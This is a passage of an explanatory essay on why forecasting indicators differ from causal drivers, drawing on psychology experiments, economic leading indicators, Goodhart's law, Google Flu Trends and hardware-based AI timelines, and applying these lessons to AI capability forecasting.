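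The formula assumes that all the series are equally good predictors, and a forecaster who knew that one was better than the rest could make more accurate forecasts from them. Still, several capability indices that correlate this closely are not much more useful for prediction than a single index.

Professionals can become overconfident in a similar way. Collins's *Additional information* describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with horse-race handicappers, who predict race results for a living. Slovic let them choose which of 88 variables to see, then gave them 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 for each race, letting them revise their predictions each time. As the handicappers received more variables, they became more confident but hardly more accurate.

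Experts may make this mistake even when they know the evidence is weak. Kahneman and Tversky describe experienced Israeli army officers who assessed candidates over several days and then predicted their final grades at officer school. The officers knew from research that such predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. The best predictions would therefore have varied only 20% to 40% as much as the actual grades, with most of them close to the average. But the officers' predictions varied almost exactly as much as the grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

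### How a causal story changes the reading of statistics

In a 1980 chapter on *causal schemas*, Tversky and Kahneman argued that people use a statistic more readily when it fits a story about causes. In their best-known example, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%, but most people say about 80%, ignoring how rare blue cabs are.

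In another version, the city has equal numbers of green and blue cabs, but green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The calculation is the same, yet people's answers are noticeably closer to 41%. The new statistic suggests that green cab drivers are careless, which could help explain the accident, whereas the number of green cabs on the road doesn't help explain it.

The evidence for causal schemas is mixed. *Non-Bayesian Inference* (Bes, Sloman and colleagues, 2012) reports that one later attempt failed to replicate the base-rate result with one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people judge an effect more probable given its cause than the cause given its effect. Other researchers could not reproduce their specific example but did find the same difference when the effect had strong alternative causes. In many such cases, people are also right to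 judge this way.

Bes and colleagues ran three experiments, with 144, 180 and 120 students at the University of Toulouse, to test whether a causal story would change people's judgments when the statistics stayed the same. In one scenario, students read that muscle tone, magnesium level and sleep quality were all high in 40% of people, all low in another 40%, and mixed in the remaining 20%. Some students also read that magnesium improved both sleep and muscle tone, while others read that the three variables formed a causal chain. The students then estimated the probability that Mary, who sleeps well, has good muscle tone.

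The answer calculated from the statistics is about 87% whichever story is true. If the six possible mixed patterns are equally common, 50% of people sleep well, made up of the 40% with three high values and half of the 20% with mixed values. About 43.3% have both good sleep and good muscle tone, and 43.3/50 is about 87%. But the students gave higher estimates when they read about a chain than when they read about a common cause. They also gave higher estimates when the known fact was the cause rather than the effect. In the two experiments that tested it, estimates were also higher when one variable affected the other directly rather than through a third.

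In the third experiment, the students saw individual cases instead of percentages. Those who saw 60 cases gave much the same estimates as those who saw five. Bes and colleagues conclude that people rely on the causal explanation and use statistics mainly when the statistics change that explanation. The students rated the common-cause story lowest, and the paper shows mathematically that a rational learner with ordinary assumptions would not do so.

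However, the differences were modest, and in the first experiment about 40% of the students gave similar answers for all the causal stories. The students' estimates were also generally too low, averaging 52% among those who received no causal story, so even the higher estimates for chains were not overestimates.

The students in these experiments were given a cause and then changed their view of the correlation, whereas the usual warning is about inferring a cause from a correlation. In AI forecasting, a plausible mechanism could similarly make an indicator look like a more reliable predictor than its record justifies. It may be true that larger models can learn more from more data, but that doesn't make the past relation between compute and benchmark scores any more precise.

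### People can tell observing from intervening

Other experiments show that ordinary people can reason well about interventions when they know the causal structure. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen. In the second, 48 students studied data on 20 chimpanzees with different levels of three fictitious substances called sonin, pixin and xanthan. Half of the students read that pixin causes the other two, and half read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Both groups saw the same data, in which each effect was high in 90% of the animals with a high level of its cause and in 10% of the rest.

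The students then imagined 20 new animals and estimated how many would have high xanthan. If pixin is the common cause, high sonin is a sign of high pixin, so the probability of high xanthan is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. But if a doctor raises sonin artificially, the sonin level is no longer evidence about pixin, which is high in half of all animals, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. In the chain, sonin is the first cause, so the probability of high xanthan should be the same whether sonin is raised or found to be high.

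The students' average estimates were close to most of the correct figures, which appear in brackets:

| Causal story | Sonin found to be high | Sonin artificially raised | Sonin found to be normal | Sonin artificially lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes both | 14.8 (16) | 9.0 (10) | 3.3 (4) | 6.3 (10) |
| Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan | 13.7 (16) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 3.1 (4) |

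The students had never seen anyone intervene, so they had to work out the 50% figure from the causal story. In the last two experiments, they also took some account of how common the cause was and how strongly it acted.

Their largest error in the table concerns lowering sonin, and a similar error appears in the third experiment, where a bacterium caused both stomach trouble and antibodies in dogs. When the bacterium was common, 15 of 20 dogs should have had antibodies whether a vet caused stomach trouble or cured it. The students estimated 13.3 if the vet caused it but only 9.0 if the vet cured it. Some of them probably treated the cured dogs as if they had simply been found healthy. If forecasters make the same mistake, they may find it harder to predict the effect of restricting an input such as compute than of adding more.

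The students' answers also varied widely. For artificially raised sonin under the common-cause story, they averaged 9.0 animals, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Some students must have been far from the right answer, even though the average was close to it.

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave 238 students at the University of Texas verbal puzzles instead of data. In one version, A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D has occurred. The students had to say whether A would still have occurred if B had not. The correct answer is yes, because removing an effect doesn't remove its cause. Of the students who read this version, 79% said yes, compared with 36% of those who read the same puzzle worded as "if A then B", with no mention of causes.

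The wording of the question also mattered. In another experiment, 78 students at Brown University read that component A of a rocket makes component B operate. When Sloman and Lagnado asked them to suppose that B was not operating, 68% said that A would still be operating. The figure was 89% when the students were asked to suppose that something had *prevented* B from operating. Under the first wording, B might have stopped because A did. A question about slower compute growth is ambiguous in the same way unless it includes the reason for the slowdown. In a 2005 paper, Sloman and Lagnado found a similar difference for causal chains in which each cause usually but not always produced its effect.

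The researchers told all these students what caused what, which gave them an important advantage over AI forecasters. People do much worse when they have to discover the structure for themselves. *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) found that people who only observed a simple causal chain systematically chose the wrong model, treating the possible causes as independent. In four further studies, reported in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people tried to identify the model behind a causal chain from imperfect data. Those who could intervene chose correctly more often than those who only watched, and having more information did not fully explain their advantage.

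Most AI forecasters can only observe, while developers who train their own models can intervene, at least on the factors they can vary.

### What studies of expert forecasters add

The largest study of expert forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Over about two decades, they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, typically dividing 100% between three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock then compared the estimates with what happened.

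On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did better than most of the experts, and statistical models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders.

Tetlock also found that experts he called "foxes" made more accurate forecasts than those he called "hedgehogs", terms he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events with one big theory, while foxes draw on many ideas and are more willing to admit exceptions. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty, where they presumably had the most material for a convincing story.

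These results suggest that experts go wrong more by relying too heavily on one causal theory than by ignoring causes. The simple extrapolations contained no causes. But Tetlock's experts mostly predicted what would happen, not what an intervention would do, and Shmueli showed that a model can predict what will happen without having the right causes.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led a team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which included advice to start from a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. The trained volunteers were roughly 10% more accurate. Because the assignment was random, the course very probably caused the improvement, but it taught several lessons, so the improvement can't be credited to base rates alone.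 The tournament's best forecasters often began with a base rate and then adjusted it for the causes at work in the particular case.

That order may be useful because people tend to forget the base rate when they have a specific story. Kahneman and Tversky showed this with short descriptions of people who were either engineers or lawyers. They told 85 participants that 30% of the people were engineers, and another 86 that 70% were. Without a description, both sets of participants gave the correct figure for the chance that a person was an engineer. With descriptions, their average estimates were 50% and 55%. Even when a description was written to reveal nothing about the person's job, participants answered 50%, whichever percentage they had been told.

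None of the studies described so far tested AI forecasters. Researchers have since scored some of these forecasters' predictions, but nobody can tell from a score whether a forecaster confused a correlate with a cause. A simple, direct test would be to show two groups of AI forecasters the same history of compute and capability and tell both that compute growth will halve, giving one group a power shortage as the reason and the other disappointing results from larger models. Only the second reason is itself evidence of weaker capability gains, so if both groups made the same forecast, they would probably be extrapolating the past trend.

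## What does the record of leading indicators in economics show?

Economists have been making forecasts from indicators and checking them against outcomes for far longer than AI forecasters have. A *leading indicator* is a series that usually changes direction before the economy as a whole does. The best-known ones have had some predictive value, but few have worked consistently across recessions, largely because recessions have different causes.

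### Choosing indicators by their timing

During a US slump, Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, looked for series that could show when a recovery was beginning. They examined 487 monthly and quarterly series, such as share prices, factory jobs and railway freight. Both worked at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private organisation whose dates for US recessions most economists accept.

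They began by dating each past recovery to the month around which upturns in different parts of the economy clustered. They then measured how many months before or after that date each series had turned, and kept 71 series with fairly consistent timing. A series generally qualified if it met the same one of three conditions in at least two-thirds of recoveries: it turned early, it turned late, or it turned within three months of the chosen date.

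Industrial share prices turned up seven months before the economy on average, but the lead varied from 18 months to none. Factory employment never turned more than two months before the economy or one month after it, so it could confirm a recovery but not forecast one.

The method relies mainly on timing, but Mitchell and Burns also considered causes. They thought an index of new orders looked promising because orders later become output. They also described a sharp rise in building permits in the spring of 1929 that came entirely from New York, where builders were rushing to file plans before a new law restricted apartment buildings. Permits had fallen in the rest of the country.

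They were cautious about the results. Railway companies' purchases had once risen strongly ahead of recoveries but no longer did. In the autumn of 1932, many of the best indicators rose together in a recovery that collapsed within months. They also warned that anyone could build an index that fitted past recoveries, and that such an index would not deserve much confidence until it had worked over several future cycles.

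Economists did go on to build such indices. The main US one is now the Leading Economic Index, from the Conference Board, a business research organisation. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, explain that it combines ten series, including factory hours, claims for unemployment insurance, building permits, share prices and consumer expectations. The index's monthly change is the sum of the components' contributions, scaled so that all ten are equally volatile. In simplified form, if component *i* changes by x_i and its changes have a standard deviation of s_i, then

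change in index = Σ w_i·x_i, where w_i = (1/s_i) / Σ_j (1/s_j).

A series that swings four times as much as another therefore gets a quarter of the weight. The weights depend only on volatility, so they don't reflect how strongly any component affects the economy.

### Measurement without theory

Burns and Mitchell developed their approach in *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946). The economist Tjalling Koopmans attacked it a year later in a review called "Measurement without Theory". He complained that they had tried to measure cycles without any economic theory of the mechanism behind them, according to Hongo's summary in *T.C. Koopmans "Measurement without Theory" (1947)*. In his best-known line, quoted in Financial Advisor's *Blame history not Biden for making recession calls so hard*, Koopmans said they studied the economy's movements like "eruptions of a mysterious volcano whose boiling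 caldron can never be penetrated".

Koopmans argued that researchers need some theory even to decide what to measure. *'Measurement without Theory' Debate* (Hendry and Morgan, 2012) reprints part of his review, which opens with the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler, who already had models in mind when they charted the planets. Koopmans also argued that an observed relation between two series combines the behaviour of consumers, firms and governments. A policy that changes how one group behaves may change the relation, so an economist who knows only the relation can't predict what the policy will do. Finally, he argued that without a probability model, nobody can judge whether a pattern in the data is more than chance.

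Rutledge Vining replied to Koopmans for the NBER in 1949. He pointed out that Koopmans's preferred theory, which built up the economy from equations for individual decisions, was itself unproven, and suggested that the business cycle might have regularities no one would find by starting from individuals. Vining also thought that exploring data and testing hypotheses were different activities, and that the strict statistical standards suited to testing could hinder discovery.

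Vining's argument is a good reason to collect series before anyone understands them. But Koopmans's point about policy still holds, because a government can't tell from a regularity found by exploration what would happen if it intervened.

### Forecasts with the data available at the time

McGuckin and Ozyildirim show that, on charts of past data, the Leading Economic Index turned before every US recession and recovery from 1959 onwards. But these charts use revised figures that forecasters didn't have at the time, and economists had changed the index's components several times with hindsight.

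Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, repeated the test using the provisional and partly revised figures available at each date, and the forecasts became substantially worse. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, the index did not help predict industrial production in this test, although the revised version did. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that economists had chosen components that fitted past recessions.

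McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked for the Conference Board, disagreed. They found that most component changes were made for other reasons, such as a series being discontinued or a better one becoming available. In their own real-time tests, the index improved forecasts of a broader measure of economic activity. But they conceded that the 1996 revision had removed two false alarms from the index's history, and that they couldn't completely rule out that components had been chosen for fit. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) also found that the index had some real-time value for predicting industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. The index probably helps forecasters, though less than the charts suggest.

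### The recessions of 1990 and 2001

In May 1989, the economists James Stock and Mark Watson began publishing a monthly estimate of the probability that the US would be in recession six months later. They had chosen seven leading indicators from a list of 55 and fitted their model to data from 1959 to 1988. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) reports that for the first year and a half, the model's errors in forecasting growth were half as large as in the data used to build it.

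Then the economy peaked in July 1990, and the model missed the recession. Its estimated probability of a recession six months ahead never rose above 14% that year. In August it predicted that economic activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity fell at a rate of 7.3%.

Part of the problem was the *yield curve*, which compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Long-term rates are usually higher. When short-term rates rise above them, the curve is *inverted*. This often happens when the central bank has raised rates and investors expect it to cut them later. The ten-year rate was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points below the one-year rate just before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981. In July 1990 it was 0.38 points above.

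Stock and Watson tried other definitions of a recession and a simpler way of combining the indicators, but neither would have made much difference. They concluded that they had picked the wrong indicators. Yet most of the 45 series they examined had also performed badly, and they didn't see how anyone could have identified the few good ones beforehand.

The next recession began in March 2001, and professional forecasters missed it too. Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, report that in late 2000 the typical forecaster expected output to grow at an annual rate of 3.3% in the first quarter of 2001, but it shrank by 0.6%. By the last quarter of 2001, forecasters put the chance that output was falling at 82%, but it grew by 2.7%.

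The indicators that had worked in 1990 were mostly not the ones that worked in 2001:

| Series | 1990 recession | 2001 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Yield curve | No sign of a recession | Pointed to a slowdown |
| Building permits | One of the few useful series | Misleading |
| Consumer expectations | One of the few useful series | Misleading |
| Gap between companies' and the government's short-term borrowing rates | No sign of a recession | No sign of a recession |

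For forecasts of output a year ahead, using the yield curve reduced the mean squared error by about a third compared with a forecast based only on past growth, while using consumer expectations more than doubled it. Averaging the forecasts from 37 indicators reduced the error by only about 6%, but a forecaster could have done this without knowing in advance which indicators would work. The composite index did better, and Filardo's *The 2001 US recession* (2004) found that models based on it performed particularly well, even with real-time data.

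Stock and Watson explain these differences by what caused each recession. Each indicator was useful when it happened to measure something close to the cause. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, brought on the recessions of the early 1980s by raising interest rates to stop inflation, and those increases would have shown up in the yield curve. In 1990, consumers cut their spending after Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil prices rose. In 2001, companies cut investment, especially in information technology, while consumer spending stayed strong.

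### The recession that did not come

Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and both the yield curve and the Leading Economic Index pointed to a recession. Two-year interest rates rose above ten-year rates in July 2022 and stayed there for about 26 months, according to BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024). NBC Los Angeles reported that this pattern, called an inversion, had given only one false alarm, in the mid-1960s, and had preceded every recession since then.

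In December 2022, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) projected that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in 2023. By January 2024, the organisation's Leading Economic Index had fallen for 20 months in a row, which had never happened without a recession, according to Business Insider's *One of the most commonly cited recession indicators that's been flashing red* (2024). That month, The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* still forecast that output would shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024.

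A month later, the Conference Board withdrew the recession forecast because six of the index's ten components had contributed positively over the previous six months. Yardeni QuickTakes (2024) pointed out that the Board's separate index of current activity had meanwhile reached a record high. US output then grew at an annual rate of about 3% in both quarters when the Board had expected it to shrink.

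The Conference Board attributed the index's weakness in January 2024 to manufacturing, high interest rates and low consumer confidence. Four of the ten components describe manufacturing, which produces about a tenth of US output, so the index can fall while most of the economy is growing.

Other explanations concern the yield curve. Goldman Sachs' *Why this yield curve may not signal a US recession* argued during the inversion that it came largely from investors expecting low interest rates in the long run, rather than from a high risk of recession. If so, the curve had inverted for a different reason than usual. Econlib (2025) argues that high rates cause a downturn only if they exceed the *natural rate*, at which policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy. On this account, the AI boom and government spending had raised the natural rate, so the Federal Reserve's policy was less restrictive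 than it looked.

These explanations are compatible, and a single episode can't show how much each contributed. An indicator can also be useful despite one miss. The New York Federal Reserve's yield-curve model put the probability of a recession by June 2025 at about 56%, according to NBC Los Angeles, which left about a 44% chance of no recession.

### Coming first is not the same as causing

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of whether one series helps to predict another. A series X *Granger-causes* Y if past values of X improve a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. In a simple version, an economist fits

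Y_t = a + b·Y_(t−1) + c·X_(t−1) + error

and checks whether *c* differs from zero. When Stock and Watson compared each indicator's forecasts with forecasts based only on past growth, they were asking much the same question.

Despite its name, the Granger causality test shows only that X comes before Y and helps predict it. Suppose that an outside shock Z affects X after one quarter and Y after two, so that X_t = Z_(t−1) and Y_t = Z_(t−2). Then Y_t = X_(t−1), and X predicts Y perfectly one quarter ahead. But changing X directly would not change Y. In AI, investment could be a common cause of this kind. If it led to more chip purchases after one year and better models after two, chip purchases would Granger-cause better models even if the chips contributed nothing.

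Expectations can also make an effect come before its cause. People send Christmas cards before Christmas, and investors sell shares before a recession because they expect profits to fall. In the earlier example, including Z in the test would remove the false result, but only if the economist knew about Z and could measure it.

### What happens when people act on a relation

Governments learned in the 1970s that a relation can change when they try to use it. The *Phillips curve* is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Uneasy Money's *T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy* applies Koopmans's objection to it. In 1976 Robert Lucas made a related argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, that people's behaviour depends on what policy they expect, so relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

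An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical economy, inflation varies around 2% for years and people expect 2%. Unemployment is 6% when inflation is 2% and 5.5% when inflation is 3%, so an economist who extends the line predicts 4% unemployment at 6% inflation. The government therefore aims for 6% inflation. Unemployment falls at first, but it returns to 6% once people expect the higher inflation. Unexpected inflation did reduce unemployment, but the economist wrongly assumed that expectations would stay the same.

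In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart stated what is now called *Goodhart's law*: a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Between 1973 and 1980, for instance, the Bank of England at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks arranged for some customers to borrow through channels outside the official totals, so the measured money supply grew more slowly than lending did. When the Bank ended the scheme, much of this lending returned to the totals and the measured money supply jumped. AI benchmarks could become less reliable in the same way if developers treat them as targets, and so could any measure that regulators use to set a limit.

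An indicator could also become less reliable because the Federal Reserve responds to its warnings. Econlib's *Lessons from a non recession* (2024) argues that if economists found an infallible sign of recession, the Federal Reserve would react to it and make the recession less likely. The sign would then stop being infallible because the Federal Reserve had acted on it.

### A driver with no correlation

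A cause can also be invisible in the data if someone is using it to keep the outcome steady. Milton Friedman compared the Federal Reserve to a thermostat in 2003 to explain how it had kept inflation stable. Suppose that a room's temperature, measured in degrees above or below the desired level, is

Y = X + Z,

where X is the heat from the furnace and Z is the effect of the weather. A perfect thermostat sets X = −Z, so Y is always zero. The furnace burns more fuel on cold days, but the room's temperature never changes and can't correlate with anything. Someone who knew only these figures might conclude that the furnace was useless and turn it off.

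An imperfect thermostat can be even more misleading. If it offsets only 80% of the weather's effect, then X = −0.8Z and Y = 0.2Z. When cold weather takes away 10 degrees, the furnace adds 8 and the room ends up 2 degrees too cold. In the data, more heating always accompanies a colder room, so the furnace appears to cool it. Recording the weather as well doesn't help, because heating and weather move exactly together. The observer needs a natural experiment, such as a furnace breakdown.

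A company that added compute whenever its new methods disappointed could produce the same pattern. Its compute would increase most when its methods were weakest, so compute would appear to matter less than it does.

### Why a forecast without causes can win

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry gave the strongest theoretical defence of forecasting without a causal model. In the late 1990s, they argued that large forecasting failures come mostly from sudden shifts in a series' average level. A causal model can be right about how the economy responds to interest rates, for example, and still keep predicting a return to an average that no longer applies.

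Suppose that growth varies randomly around 3% a year, with a variance of 1, and that the average then drops to 0% for reasons outside the model. The causal model goes on predicting 3%. A forecaster with no theory simply predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's. Their mean squared errors are:

| Period | Causal model | "Same as last year" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 2 |
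| The year of the shift | 10 | 11 |
| Every later year | 10 | 2 |

The simple rule is less accurate in normal times because it treats each year's random variation as permanent. Neither method predicts the shift, but the simple rule adapts within a year afterwards and the causal model doesn't. In this example, the rule is more accurate after any shift larger than one percentage point, which is the standard deviation of the random variation.

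Clements and Hendry also showed that forecasters can correct a causal model's next forecast by adding its latest error. Here, the corrected forecast would match the simple rule's. Forecasters could still use the model to estimate the effect of an interest-rate cut, which they can't do with the simple rule. A poor forecast after a shift is therefore weak evidence against a model's causal claims.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

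AI forecasters can use the same real-time test. New results can change the Epoch Capabilities Index's scores for old models, so a fair test of its forecasting value would use the scores that were available at the time, as Diebold and Rudebusch did with economic data. The recessions of 1990 and 2001 also have a parallel in AI, where an indicator closely tied to one source of progress can fail when another source takes over, as pretraining loss did when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

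AI differs from the economy mainly in having no repeated cycles. Mitchell and Burns could check pig iron production against 15 business cycles, and they considered three or four cycles a short record. AI capability has risen more or less continuously, with perhaps one or two changes of pace, and METR's time-horizon series goes back only to 2019. Nobody can calculate how often an AI indicator gives a false alarm, or how far ahead it turns, without several turning points to compare it with. AI forecasters therefore can't use economists' experience to decide which of their own indicators to trust.

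AI developers can run experiments, whereas economists couldn't repeat 1990 with different interest rates. But even developers can't rerun the industry's past decade with less investment.

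## How have technology forecasts built on indicators turned out?

Some technology forecasts based on indicators failed because the link between the indicator and the outcome changed, and others because a cheaper input left the real obstacle in place. Few failed because the forecaster thought the indicator caused the outcome. Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low, including many that extrapolated a trend.

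### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the US that were for flu-like illness. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from clinics and publishes them six days after each week ends. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, explain that Google's estimates had no such delay, so they were always at least a week ahead. Although searches don't cause flu, they could be used to estimate it as long as people with flu kept searching as they had before.

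Google's engineers chose 45 search terms for Flu Trends out of about 50 million by comparing them with 1,152 past CDC figures. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If an unrelated term had a one-in-a-million chance of matching well, about 50 unrelated terms would, more than the engineers used. Some strong matches were about high-school basketball, whose season overlaps with the flu season, and the engineers removed these by hand. But the terms they kept still tracked winter as well as flu, and Flu Trends missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

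Google then revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes at least part of the error to changes in Google's search engine and to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports. Google started suggesting additional searches in June 2011, and by February 2012 it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu.

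Google could have avoided most of these errors without a theory of flu. A projection from older CDC reports and the time of year was off by 0.31 percentage points on average, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends, and combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Kandula and Shaman corrected each Flu Trends estimate using the CDC's and Google's figures for the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Flu Trends had performed very badly. Adding the corrected estimates to the CDC's data also improved flu forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two regions. Searches were therefore a useful indicator, but Google had relied for too long on a relationship between searches and flu that its own products were changing.

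### Cheaper research, fewer drugs

Drug discovery is a harder case because its indicators measured things that plausibly do help find drugs. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell writes that research tools became more efficient much as computer chips did, and that DNA sequencing improved even faster. Yet the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, that number has halved about every nine years since 1950. Scannell and his colleagues named the pattern "Eroom's law", reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

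*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) suggested several causes of the decline. A new drug has to improve on existing ones, and regulators have become stricter. Companies also moved towards testing molecules against a single biological target, although scientists did not fully understand most diseases.

A simple model shows how better screening can fail to produce better drugs. Suppose that a company tests *n* molecules in the laboratory and develops the one with the highest score. If laboratory scores have a correlation ρ with the effect in patients, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected effect of the chosen molecule is

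effect = ρ × E(n),

where E(n) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws, in standard deviations. E(n) is about 3.24 for 1,000 molecules and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Molecules tested | Correlation between laboratory score and effect in patients | Expected effect of the chosen molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 |

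Testing ten times as many molecules helps about as much as raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes from 0.5 to 0.6. A company that uses a cheaper but less predictive test can therefore test ten times as many molecules and still end up with a weaker drug. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument in 2016 with a more detailed model.

Cheap screening helps, other things being equal, but a forecaster who expected it to produce more drugs per dollar would have been wrong, because the number fell. The decline doesn't show that cheap screening did harm. Regulation and competition from older drugs were changing at the same time, and the decline might have been steeper without better tools.

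### Dating human-level AI from hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated when AI would reach human level by extrapolating the falling price of computing to the point where computers would match the brain's processing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of the retina and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. Kurzweil used 2 × 10^16 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

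| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Early: Virginia Tech built such a machine for about $5 million in 2003 |
| Moravec: the same speed for $1,000 by 2030 | Early: graphics cards costing less than $1,000 were this fast by about 2017 |
| Moravec: robots with human intelligence common within fifty years | Not due until 2038 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 by 2019 | Missed by a factor of more than 100 |
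| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Apparently early: GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |

In the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This result doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet, which is on a much longer version of the test.

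The hardware Moravec forecast arrived earlier than he predicted, but nothing like human-level AI came with it. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test now looks reasonable or even cautious, although the hardware he forecast was late. The price of a computer with the brain's processing power was therefore a poor guide to the timing of AI, whichever estimate of that power a forecaster used.

One reason is that both men estimated the speed needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more computation. Moravec's computer would perform about 10^22 operations in thirty years. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, implies that OpenAI used about 10^21 operations to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that was nowhere near human level. The same article discusses future training runs of 10^27 operations. Developers have approached that scale by spending billions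 of dollars on data centres, and the computing power that $1,000 buys is no guide to whether they would spend that much. Cotra's biological anchors report corrected this by estimating training compute and the money available to pay for it.

Hardware could still be an important driver of AI progress. The mistake was to assume that AI would arrive when one measure of hardware crossed a threshold.

### Does production make things cheaper?

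Researchers have studied the difference between indicators and drivers most thoroughly in the costs of manufactured goods. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this *Wright's law* or an *experience curve*. Governments often use it to justify subsidies, on the theory that paying for more production will make a product cheap enough to compete. An alternative is a general version of *Moore's law*, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much companies produce.

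Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. However, Wright's law had some advantage because the test used actual production in the year being forecast, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

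The engineer Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. Suppose that costs fall at a steady rate *m* and cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*:

cost = A·e^(−mt) and production = B·e^(gt).

Solving the second equation for *t* and substituting it into the first gives

cost = constant × production^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and that the exponents they measured were close to m/g.

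For example, if costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year. Both laws fit this history perfectly and make the same forecast. But if a subsidy makes production double every 18 months, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by about 14% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%. This is the same problem the three analysts faced, with production in place of training compute.

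Combining both explanations in one formula doesn't solve the problem. Nagy and colleagues tried one proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Nordhaus also warned that estimates of learning from experience are likely to be too high, because low prices increase sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out the argument. Let costs fall at a rate *a* for reasons unrelated to production, and by *b*% for each 1% increase in cumulative production. Let demand grow at a rate *d* for outside reasons, and rise by ε% for each 1% fall in price. With steady growth, a researcher who compares costs with production, and ignores everything else, will find that a 1% increase in production goes with a cost reduction of

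(a + b·d) / (a·ε + d) per cent.

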